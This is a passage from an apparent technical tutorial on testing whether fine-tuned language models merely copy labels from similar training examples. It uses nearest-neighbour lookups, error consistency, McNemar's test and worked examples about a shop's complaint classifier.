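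WinoGrande's twin sentences probably don't explain this result. The dataset's writers produced pairs of sentences that share at least 70% of their words but often have opposite answers. If one twin were in the training set and the other in the test set, the lookup would tend to copy the wrong answer, which would push its accuracy below 50%, but its accuracy is 50%. Split twins must also be rare, because the average test item shares only 33% of its words with its nearest neighbour in the general embedding.

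A likelier explanation is that the embedding comes from the wrong place. Engineers often fine-tune models for this kind of task by filling the gap with each option in turn, scoring the two completed sentences and choosing the one with the higher score. The answer "first option" then comes from comparing the two scores, so no single embedding contains it. Kambhatla and colleagues describe one method for all their classification tasks, in which a layer picks a label from a single embedding, and do not say whether they used a different method for WinoGrande.

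If it did not, the embedding must still contain the answer, because the last layer reads it from there. But the answer could be too small a part of the embedding to affect cosine similarity much. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding describe the scene, and the sign of the third gives the answer. A test item at (8, 6, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to a training item at (8, 6, −1), which has the opposite answer, and only 0.96 to one at (6, 8, 1), which has the same answer. The lookup compares all three numbers, so it would pick the item with the opposite answer, even though the last layer can read the correct answer from the third number alone.

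The explanation also can't simply be that "first option" means something different in every item, because the letters in MMLU are just as arbitrary and Doimo and colleagues still found clusters by letter. Their models produce the letter from a single embedding, which fits the idea that the WinoGrande model did not produce its answer that way, but their models are also at least 20 times larger than RoBERTa-large.

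A quick test would be to train a linear classifier on the stored WinoGrande embeddings. If it scores about 78%, the embeddings contain the answer, but other information in them dominates cosine similarity. If it scores about 50%, the model probably computes the answer elsewhere. Until someone runs this test, the 29-point gap is poor evidence that the WinoGrande model reasons in a way the MNLI model does not.

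### Image networks that agree with their neighbours

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, ran this kind of lookup inside networks that classify pictures. They trained three networks of different depths on handwritten digits and on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. Their lookup used the embedding just before the last layer and k = 30. To measure agreement, they defined

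$$P_{\text{SAME}}=p\big(f_{k\text{NN}}(s)=f_{\text{network}}(s)\big)$$

which is the probability that the lookup and the network give picture $s$ the same label, right or wrong. It rose during training and with the depth of the network, and it approached 100% for the deepest one.

Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that the network's predictions rely on a nearest-neighbour search in its learned space, but their own comparison weakens that interpretation. They also fitted a support vector machine and a logistic regression to the same embeddings. These classifiers draw boundaries between categories without looking up neighbours, and they too agreed with the network very often. Once a network has sorted pictures into well-separated groups, almost any method will give them the same labels, so agreement cannot show which method the network resembles.

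The more telling experiment used random labels, which a network can fit only by storing them. Here Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities as well as labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the probability the lookup gives to category $i$, and $q_i$ is the network's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With true labels, the divergence followed the same course on test pictures as on training pictures. With random labels, it did so only until the network had fitted the whole training set, and then it fell towards zero on training pictures and rose on test pictures.

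The effect was milder with real labels, and appeared when the researchers forced the network to overfit by training it on part of the data without the usual safeguards. The two curves diverged at about the time training accuracy reached 100%, or 90% for the 100-category photographs. The rise on test pictures was slight for the digits and the 10-category photographs.

From these results, Cohen and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour behaviour on new data is a sign of generalisation, by which they mean success on unseen pictures as opposed to storing arbitrary labels. A network that has stored random labels has learned nothing useful for labelling a new picture, whose neighbours will have labels that disagree with one another. This conclusion is compatible with using a lookup to detect label copying. A model that labels new complaints by their likeness to old ones would also tend to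 give them the same labels as their nearest neighbours, and so would pass Cohen and colleagues' test.

The difference in embeddings explains the rest of the conflict. The lookup inside the fine-tuned model's own representation measured distance in a space that training had shaped to fit the labels. A general embedding fixes what counts as similar before fine-tuning starts, so a lookup must use one if its match with the model is to show that resemblance would have been enough. The WinoGrande model also does well on new items while its lookup is at chance, so a failed lookup does not show that a model generalises poorly.

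Their measure needs no true labels, so the shop could compute it on this month's messages before anyone had sorted them. If agreement is much lower there than on the original test set, the model's learned arrangement may not cover some of the new messages. Cohen and colleagues did not study language models, so the shop would first have to check that interpretation on labelled messages.

### Approximate retrieval and learned similarity

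People disagree about what this kind of result implies about language models in general. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that these models perform "universal approximate retrieval", rebuilding likely continuations from their training text word by word. On this view, fine-tuning a model on planning problems and their solutions only turns planning into retrieval from memory, so better scores afterwards do not show that the model can plan.

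Kambhampati's main evidence comes from Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs were unaffected. This shows that GPT-4 relied on familiar names, but not that it was retrieving plans, because unfamiliar names could also disrupt a real but fragile ability to plan. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do. Kambhampati's remark about fine-tuning is less dated because it concerns what a test score can prove. The shop could easily run a similar disguise test by replacing product and courier names with invented ones and checking which labels change.

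The opposing view is that knowing a task mostly means judging well which examples are similar. To place the pair about dances near the pair about hotels, the MNLI model had to work out that, in each pair, the first statement leaves open whether the second is true. On this view, the model has done the difficult part before the lookup copies a label.

Much of this dispute is about whether similarity should be measured with a general embedding or with the fine-tuned model's own representation. If retrieval means copying from texts that are similar under a general embedding, the retrieval claim is testable, and it fails on MNLI by 44 points with the SimCSE embedding. If the model may use any similarity it has learned, the claim is consistent with nearly every result in the table above, but it no longer conflicts with the view that the model understands the task.

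### Fine-tuning as a weighted vote

Both views can appeal to a piece of theory that writes a fine-tuned model's output as a sum over its training examples. The argument starts with one step of training on one example $x_i$. The step changes the model's weights $\theta$ by $-\eta\,\chi_i\nabla f(x_i)$, where $f$ is the model's output, $\nabla f$ says how the output responds to each weight, $\eta$ is the step size and $\chi_i$ measures how wrong the output was. If the step is small, the output for a new text $x$ changes by about

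$$-\eta\,\chi_i\,\langle\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x_i)\rangle=-\eta\,\chi_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

The function $K$ is called the neural tangent kernel. It is a measure of similarity: two texts are similar if their outputs depend on the weights in the same way. If $K$ stays the same throughout fine-tuning, the steps add up to

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the untuned model's output and each $a_i$ collects the steps taken on example $i$. Suppose the untuned model gives a new message a "billing" score of 0.2. A similar billing example with $K=3$ and $a=0.2$ adds 0.6, a less similar delivery example with $K=1$ and $a=-0.3$ takes away 0.3, and the new score is 0.5. This resembles a similarity-weighted lookup, except that every training example votes and training sets the weight of each vote.

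Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether real fine-tuning works like this, using RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, a predictor built from the kernel could reach at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. Only 8 of those 12 also met their two conditions for kernel behaviour, that the output changes roughly in proportion to changes in the weights and that the kernel stays roughly fixed. They set the thresholds by hand, and the one for proportionality is lenient, since a linear approximation passes if it recovers half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

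With 64 examples per label, the kernel scored 89.2% on SST-2 and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On MNLI, the kernel scored 60.4% and fine-tuning 68.7%. The kernel did much better when the researchers turned each task into filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was [great/terrible]" to a review. They argue that this helps because the pretrained model can then nearly do the task already, so its weights need to change only a little. For MNLI, the added words often produced ungrammatical sentences.

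Later work suggests that fine-tuning can stay closer to the kernel account with little loss of accuracy. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for moving away from the original weights. On SST-2, a moderate penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.2%. But the gap between the model's predictions and those of its linear approximation shrank by only about a fifth, and without the penalty nothing guarantees that fine-tuning stays near the approximation. The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about large models.

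Even where the kernel account holds, it does not show that a model copies labels. Training a linear rule, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, builds $w$ as a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w=\sum_i a_i x_i$, so the rule can also be written as $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$. Even a model that only counts the word "refund" fits this form. In the kernel account, pretraining fixes the similarity $K$ before fine-tuning begins. This describes light fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, but it is a poor description of RoBERTa-large on MNLI's 392,000 examples, where fine-tuning almost completely changed which texts were neighbours.

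*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the kernel as a stand-in for fine-tuning, to estimate which training examples helped or hurt a prediction without retraining the model.

### Adding a lookup to a language model

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a lookup to a language model and measured what it added. They ran the finished model over its own training text and stored an embedding of each passage along with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the 1,024 most similar stored passages and gives the word after each one a weight that shrinks with distance. It then blends the two predictions:

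$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{k\text{NN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

With the best $\lambda$, 0.25, the lookup lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The model had already trained on every passage in the store, so if it had been good at retrieving from its training text, looking up the same text again should have added little.

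Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a version of the model that predicted every word of the training text perfectly. Blending it with the original lowered perplexity on validation text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the lookup. Blending in a model based on short word sequences lowered it by about 0.2. The lookup's gain therefore depended on how the original model represents similarity between passages, and could not be matched by memorising the training text or comparing short word sequences. The researchers conclude that learning similarity is easier than predicting the next word. This supports the view that much of what a language model learns is similarity, at least for a model of 247 million parameters.

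The lookup helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) later tested such systems on a wider range of tasks in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. The systems did well when patterns in the input were enough to determine the answer, but struggled when the answer required combining several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval. Reasoning therefore takes more than finding the right passages, and a fine-tuned model that handles such problems well must be doing something that this kind of lookup does not.

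Neighbours can also be used as training data. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) classified photographs into 1,000 categories, using a general embedding to find the training pictures nearest to each test picture. A majority vote among those neighbours predicted poorly. Briefly retraining the classifier's last layer on the same neighbours was more accurate than the vote, and reached 79.4% compared with 78.3% for the ordinary classifier.

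Most neighbours of "You charged me for delivery twice" may be delivery complaints, so a vote would return "delivery". If the few neighbours labelled "billing" all mention a charge, a small classifier fitted to the neighbours could use that to label the message correctly. A fine-tuned model that beats the lookup on such a message may be doing no more than this classifier does. To find out, the shop can fit a logistic regression to the 50 or so nearest training messages of each test message, still using the general embedding, and report its accuracy next to the vote's.

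## Comparing the two item by item

Suppose the shop adds a fourth category, "account", and tests on 1,000 new messages. The lookup labels 68% of them correctly, and two fine-tuned models, A and B, score 70% each. A and B may be right about quite different messages, even though their accuracy is the same and each seems to add only two points to what resemblance alone can achieve. Only comparing the results message by message can show whether they are.

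### The four cells

For each message, the shop records whether the model was right and whether the lookup was right. Every message then falls into one of four cells.

| | Both right ($R$) | Only the model right ($M$) | Only the lookup right ($L$) | Both wrong ($W$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 660 | 40 | 20 | 280 |
| Model B | 500 | 200 | 180 | 120 |

With $N$ messages in all, the model's accuracy is $(R+M)/N$ and the lookup's is $(R+L)/N$. Subtracting one from the other removes the messages that both got right:

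$$\frac{R+M}{N}-\frac{R+L}{N}=\frac{M-L}{N}$$

The difference in accuracy is therefore the share of messages that only the model gets right minus the share that only the lookup gets right. This is two percentage points for both A, (40 − 20)/1,000, and B, (200 − 180)/1,000. The gap fixes the difference between $M$ and $L$ but not their sizes. With these accuracies, $M$ could be anything from 20 to 320.

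A more useful figure is the share of the lookup's mistakes that the model avoids, $M/(M+W)$. Of the 320 messages the lookup gets wrong, A gets 40 right (12.5%) and B gets 200 right (62.5%). A model can't get these messages right by copying the lookup's label, so they are the place to look for generalisation. Blind guessing among the four labels would get about 25% of them right, so something must be biasing A towards wrong labels on these messages, though it need not be the neighbours.

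B also fails on 180 (26%) of the 680 messages that the lookup gets right, while A fails on 3%. So B hasn't simply learned to label by resemblance and then improved on it.

The size of $M$ depends on which lookup the shop uses, since a lookup with a different embedding might get some of A's 40 messages right. A stricter count includes only the messages that two or three well-tuned lookups all get wrong. Adding a dozen more lookups would be a mistake, because with only four labels, some lookup would soon pick the right one by chance.

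### Whether the accuracies differ

Could the two-point gap be due to chance? The standard test for two classifiers run on the same items is McNemar's test, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, note. If the model and the lookup were equally accurate in the long run, the messages that only one of them gets right should split about evenly between $M$ and $L$. The test measures how uneven the split is:

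$$\chi^2=\frac{(M-L)^2}{M+L}$$

For A this is (40 − 20)²/60 = 6.7, and for B it is (200 − 180)²/380 = 1.1. If the two accuracies were really equal, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. A value as high as A's would occur about 1% of the time, and one as high as B's about 30%.

Anyone who took this for a test of copying would get the answer backwards. A agrees with the lookup almost everywhere, and it is A that "significantly" beats the lookup. The reason lies in how much the gap can vary by chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the accuracies are equal, the variance of the measured gap is the share of items on which exactly one predictor is right, divided by $N$:

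$$\mathrm{SE}_A=\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{1000}}=0.8\text{ points}\qquad \mathrm{SE}_B=\sqrt{\frac{0.38}{1000}}=1.9\text{ points}$$

A gap of two points is 2.6 standard errors for A but only one for B. The test can detect smaller gaps in models that follow the lookup more closely. With 4,000 messages in the same proportions, B's statistic would be 4.2, which passes the threshold, even though B would work the same way as before.

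The test is still worth running, because a model's lead over the lookup might be noise. A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. For A, this would put the standard error at 2.1 points and make the gap look like noise. Kübler and colleagues estimate that in typical comparisons of a language model with a compressed version of itself, the same mistake makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is.

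When $M+L$ is small, the exact version of the test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which one method alone gets 8 right and the other alone gets 1. The exact test computes the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is 20/512, or 3.9%. The formula above would give about 2%.

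### Agreement beyond chance

To measure how closely a model follows the lookup, it is natural to count the messages on which they are both right or both wrong. This is 94% for A and 62% for B. But two accurate predictors will often be right together even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. If the predictors have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and succeed independently, the expected agreement is

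$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Both models have the same accuracy, so the figure is the same for each: 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.572. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$$\kappa_A=\frac{0.94-0.572}{0.428}=0.86\qquad \kappa_B=\frac{0.62-0.572}{0.428}=0.11$$

Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

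*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a classifier that copies another's result with some fixed probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that probability. A's results therefore look like those of a model that repeats the lookup's success or failure on about 86% of messages, and B's like those of one that does so on 11%. The correction for the two-point difference in accuracy is tiny. However, copying is only one way to produce these patterns of results.

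Klein and colleagues also recommend bootstrapping an interval for κ. The shop randomly draws 1,000 messages from its 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It repeats this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the values. The interval is roughly 0.83 to 0.89 for A and 0.05 to 0.18 for B. Intervals are much wider with a few hundred items. In Klein and colleagues' simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items.

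κ is misleading when the accuracies are far apart. Take the MNLI scores given earlier, 89.9% for the fine-tuned model and 45.9% for the lookup. Even if the model got every item right that the lookup got right, they would agree on only 56% of items, against 46.7% expected by chance, so κ could not exceed 0.17. A low κ there would say little about copying. The accuracies are informative enough by themselves, because they guarantee that the model was right on at least 81% of the items the lookup missed.

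For less extreme gaps, it helps to compare the number of shared errors with the maximum possible. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) does this for pairs of language models that judge the same true-or-false claims. Two predictors cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, which is 300 in the shop's case. If their errors were independent, the expected number shared would be 0.30 × 0.32 × 1,000 = 96. A shares 280 errors with the lookup, which is (280 − 96)/(300 − 96) = 90% of the way from independence to the maximum. B shares 120, which is 12% of the way.

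### Why two predictors fail together

Two predictors can agree simply because some messages are harder than others. Suppose 700 of the shop's messages are easy and 300 are misleading. A model and a lookup each get 97% of the easy ones and 5% of the misleading ones right, and within each group their successes are independent. We would then expect both to be right on 700 × 0.97² + 300 × 0.05² = 659 messages and both to be wrong on 700 × 0.03² + 300 × 0.95² = 271. Each would be the only one right on about 35. This is nearly A's table, and κ is 0.84, although the example involves no copying.

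Image classifiers come close to this in practice. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of an image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing the architecture, the training method or only the random starting point. κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the test photographs right and the same 14.3% wrong. People who saw pairs of photographs, one easy for networks and one impossible, could tell which was which with 81% accuracy.

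When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs on which nearly all networks agreed, κ fell, in many cases close to zero. They conclude that the difficulty of the photographs had caused the agreement. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because removing those photographs removes mostly agreements. A better check would measure difficulty with models outside the comparison. The shop could have several language models label the messages from written instructions, without any of its training labels. It could then group the messages by how many of those models are right and calculate κ within each group. In the invented example above, κ would be zero within both the easy and the misleading groups. If A's κ stays high within every group, difficulty as measured by those models does not explain it.

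Easy messages also tend to have neighbours that all carry the same label, and a model that understands the message will give that label too. Narnoli and Surdeanu worried that this might explain why language models with labelled examples in the prompt so often agreed with a nearest-neighbour lookup. They still found high agreement on items whose neighbours had different labels. Unanimous neighbours are therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement, but some of it could still arise because the same items are easy or hard for both methods.

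Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems using the same strategy. They compare this to sorting algorithms, which can take quite different steps and always produce the same list. Their highest κ, 0.79, came from two image networks of different design, neither with access to the other's answers. A's 0.86 is therefore high but not unheard of for predictors that work separately. B's 0.11 is stronger evidence, because a model that mostly copied from this lookup's neighbours could hardly differ so much from the lookup in which messages it got wrong. B might still copy from texts that another embedding would count as neighbours.

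### Sharing a wrong label

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the model answers "billing" and the lookup answers "returns". Comparing the actual labels is a better test of copying, because a model that follows the neighbours should usually give the same wrong label as the lookup when both are wrong.

With four categories, each message has three wrong labels, so random errors would match a third of the time. Suppose A and the lookup both mislabel the same 280 messages and give the same wrong label on 238 of them, or 85%. Random errors would match on about 93, with a standard deviation of 8, so A's result is far too high to be chance. Suppose B and the lookup both mislabel 120 messages and match on 42, or 35%. Random errors would match on about 40, so B's result is consistent with chance. If A had matched on only 95 of its 280, its high κ would have seemed to come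 from the same messages being hard for both.

A third is usually too low a figure for chance, however, because some mistakes are more common than others. Take 100 messages about returns that both predictors get wrong. If the model labels 80 of them "delivery", 15 "billing" and 5 "account", and the lookup labels 80 "delivery", 10 "billing" and 10 "account", then independent errors would match at a rate of

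$$0.80\times0.80+0.15\times0.10+0.05\times0.10=0.66$$

The shop should do this calculation for each true label and average the results, weighted by number of messages. Alternatively, it can shuffle the lookup's wrong labels among messages with the same true label, count the matches, and repeat a thousand times to see how much the count varies.

Even this corrected figure doesn't account for what makes a particular item misleading, which can have a large effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian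 Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has the most extreme cases, among 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. On one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 did.

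These models were not looking up each other's answers, so a match rate of 60%, or even 87%, can arise without copying. A comparison with models that have never seen the shop's labels is more informative. The shop can take the messages that A and the lookup both get wrong and check how often those models give the lookup's label when they are wrong too. If they match it 55% of the time and A matches it 85% of the time, the wording of the messages probably accounts for most of A's matches, and the remaining 30 or so percentage points could be due to fine-tuning.

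Very high rates are harder to explain by attractive wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one built on the other, matched on 97% of their shared errors. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.87%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them, but a rate that far above the average suggests there may be one.

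Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. Strong embeddings usually come from language models too, so improving both the fine-tuned model and the nearest-neighbour baseline may raise the shop's match rate for reasons unrelated to its training messages.

Wrong test labels also inflate the rate of shared errors. If staff misfiled a billing complaint under "returns", a model and a lookup that both answer "billing" will count as sharing an error. Someone should read a sample of the shared errors before drawing conclusions from them.

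Any agreement that remains after these checks may still not be copying, because a model can arrive at the neighbour's label in another way. Suppose the staff who labelled the training messages tended to put anything that mentioned delivery under "delivery". A model could learn that habit as a rule and apply it to "You charged me for delivery twice". The lookup would give the same wrong label because it copies from a message that the staff had labelled that way. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) offers a related warning from a comparison of models' written reasoning in English and in other languages. When the final answers agreed, the reasoning differed most on hard questions, where shared wrong answers were also concentrated. To separate a learned rule from copying, the shop would have to change the neighbours' labels and train again, as a later section describes.

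### A single score for both kinds of agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine agreement on right answers and agreement on wrong ones in a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency but counts two different wrong labels as a disagreement. For $C$ categories, the agreement expected by chance becomes

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{C-1}$$

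In the shop's case this is 0.476 + 0.096/3 = 0.508. A and the lookup give the same label on 660 + 238 messages, and B and the lookup on 500 + 42, so

$$\text{CAPA}_A=\frac{0.898-0.508}{0.492}=0.79\qquad \text{CAPA}_B=\frac{0.542-0.508}{0.492}=0.07$$

If A's wrong labels had matched the lookup's only at the chance rate of one in three, its CAPA would have been 0.50 and its error consistency would still have been 0.86. CAPA therefore responds to shared wrong labels, but 0.50 is still high for a model whose wrong labels show no sign of copying. Anyone testing for copying should report the match rate on shared errors separately, because a single score mixes that rate with the effect of difficulty. CAPA's chance term also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong labels, which makes common confusions look like extra similarity. Goel and colleagues mention that the term could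 use the actual frequency of each category instead.

The full version of CAPA uses probabilities. For each item, it multiplies the probabilities that the two predictors give to each label and adds up the products. A lookup with k = 10 can supply probabilities from its votes. If seven of the ten neighbours are labelled "delivery" and three "billing", the lookup gives those labels 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement on that message is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Predictors that narrowly favour different labels score higher than predictors that confidently favour different labels. However, uncertain predictors get a low score even when their probabilities are identical. If both gave 0.5 to each label, their agreement would be only 0.5.

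### Tasks with two labels

The shared-wrong-label test is uninformative when a task has only two labels, such as "favourable" and "unfavourable" for reviews. Each item has only one wrong label, so two predictors that are both wrong must have given the same one. The match rate is therefore 100% whether the model copies from the training set or has never seen it. CAPA without probabilities doesn't help either, because with two labels it reduces to error consistency.

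One option is to divide the labels more finely before training, if the data allow it. A review site could replace "favourable" and "unfavourable" with one to five stars and then see which wrong rating the model gives. Otherwise the comparison has to use how strongly the model leans towards each label, as *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) does for a model that reads a cancer patient's notes. The researchers showed the model five similar patients with known outcomes. They then measured how far its answer depended on those outcomes and how far on its own reading of the notes, in a regression of the form

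$$z_i=\beta_{\text{zs}}\,z_i^{0}+\beta_d\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the log-odds of the model's answer when it is given the examples, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The log-odds from the notes alone is $z_i^{0}$, the number of deaths among the five patients is $d_i$, and the residual is $\varepsilon_i$. A large $\beta_d$ means the model's answer varies with the neighbours' labels even among patients with the same $z_i^{0}$.

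This works well when the neighbours are in the prompt, because the researchers can remove them. Fine-tuning builds the training examples into the model's weights, so the shop can't get an answer from the same model without the neighbours. The closest substitute is the untuned model's answer, but that also lacks everything else learned in fine-tuning. A large $\beta_d$ could then mean only that the fine-tuned model had learned the task and that neighbours' labels tend to be right.

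### When the labels are numbers

Suppose the shop wants to predict the star rating a customer will leave. Scoring each prediction as right or wrong is too crude here, and the four cells would depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The shop can instead compute each predictor's error, the predicted rating minus the true one, and correlate the model's errors with the lookup's. If the model follows the neighbours, its errors should go in the same direction as the lookup's.

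The raw correlation between the errors exaggerates the similarity of the model and the lookup, because both errors contain the same true rating. If a model always predicts 3.9 stars and a lookup always returns 4.0, both are too high for unhappy customers and too low for happy ones. Their errors correlate perfectly, though neither uses anything in the message. The same happens to a lesser degree when real predictions stay close to the average, and averaging over many neighbours pulls the lookup's predictions towards it.

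Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 language models on estimating quantities like those in back-of-the-envelope problems. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Across 529 questions, the models' average errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.83. Removing the trend with the size of the true answer lowered this to 0.69. A few extreme questions also inflated the original figure, and correlating ranks instead of raw errors gave a value in the mid-0.60s.

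The shop can remove the trend with a partial correlation. If $r_{ml}$ is the correlation between the model's and the lookup's errors, and $r_{my}$ and $r_{ly}$ are their correlations with the true rating, then

$$r_{ml\cdot y}=\frac{r_{ml}-r_{my}r_{ly}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{my}^2)(1-r_{ly}^2)}}$$

If $r_{ml}$ is 0.8 and the other two correlations are both −0.7, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.61. About a quarter of the original correlation came from the tendency to stay near the average.

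The remaining correlation has several possible causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič list knowledge from similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error against a human rating. The errors correlated at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. A correlation of 0.61 between the shop's model and its lookup would therefore be ordinary, even if neither was copied from the other. A correlation of 0.95 would be much harder to explain without the neighbours' influence, especially if models not trained on the shop's ratings came out near 0.6 against the same lookup.

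## Breaking results down by neighbour label, similarity and cluster

If the shop's model mislabels 300 of 1,000 messages, the mistakes may be spread evenly, or most may come from messages about one new product. Accuracy is 70% in both cases. The shop can see where the mistakes fall by splitting the test messages by the label of their nearest training message, their similarity to the training set, or the cluster of related texts they belong to.

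### Match and mismatch items

A match item has the same true label as its nearest training example, and a mismatch item has a different one. A lookup with k = 1 therefore gets every match item right and every mismatch item wrong. If the shop's lookup used k = 1, its 1,000 messages divide into 680 match items and 320 mismatch items. Model A is right on 97.1% of the match items and 12.5% of the mismatch items. Model B is right on 73.5% of the match items and 62.5% of the mismatch items.

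A simple model of copying gives the gap between these figures a meaning. Suppose a model copies the neighbour's label on a fraction $c$ of items, and on the rest is right with probability $a$ in both groups. Then

$$\text{match accuracy}=c+(1-c)\,a\qquad \text{mismatch accuracy}=(1-c)\,a$$

and the gap is exactly $c$. This gives 85% for A and 11% for B. In practice, mismatch items are often harder for other reasons, which also widens the gap, so it is better to treat the figure as a rough ceiling on copying from that neighbour.

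Kambhatla and colleagues broke down the results of their fine-tuned RoBERTa-large this way, using the SimCSE embedding to find neighbours. The figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mismatch items, share of test set | Accuracy on match items | Accuracy on mismatch items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 10.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 28.9 |
| TweetEval | 18.9 | 97.1 | 83.2 | 13.9 |
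| SST-2 | 21.1 | 98.7 | 88.6 | 10.1 |
| IMDb | 27.3 | 96.9 | 90.2 | 6.7 |
| MRPC | 37.3 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 7.8 |
| WinoGrande | 48.2 | 78.2 | 78.6 | −0.4 |
| MNLI | 54.1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 3.5 |
| ANLI | 64.5 | 62.6 | 54.5 | 8.1 |

Even on AG News, which has the widest gap, the model gets most mismatch items right, while pure copying would get them all wrong. Its mistakes on these items make up 3.1% of the test set, so copying from these neighbours can have lowered its accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points.

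The gaps are hard to compare across datasets. Only a tenth of AG News items are mismatches, so they are likely to be odd cases, such as business stories about sport. More than half of MNLI items are mismatches, so most of them are ordinary.

On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large shows no gap in accuracy between match and mismatch items, give or take about five points. This is the cleanest test of the eight because the lookup is close to guessing, so chance largely decides whether an item is a match, and the two groups should be about equally hard. A model that copied from these neighbours would still do worse on the mismatch items. However, RoBERTa-large could be copying from texts that are similar in some other way.

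Rare labels can produce a gap between match and mismatch items even when the model isn't copying. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models classify political texts, with the most similar labelled examples in the prompt. In a collection of news reports about protests, at least one of the ten retrieved examples had the right label for 94% of reports, but for only 12% of those labelled "demonstration". Nearly all items with a rare label are mismatches, and a model may do badly on them because it has seen few examples of that label. The shop should therefore also compare match and mismatch items within each true label.

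### When several neighbours disagree

A single neighbour is a crude guide to how strongly the training set points to a label. With k = 10, the shop can separate messages whose neighbours all agree from those whose neighbours are split. Mishra and colleagues did this for sentences from party manifestos, which have 49 possible labels. They compared a majority vote among eight neighbours with two language models that saw the same neighbours in the prompt (accuracy in per cent):

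| Neighbours' labels | Vote | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 93.8 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| At least four different labels | 41.9 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| Two leading labels almost level | 28.9 | 47.6 | 49.2 |

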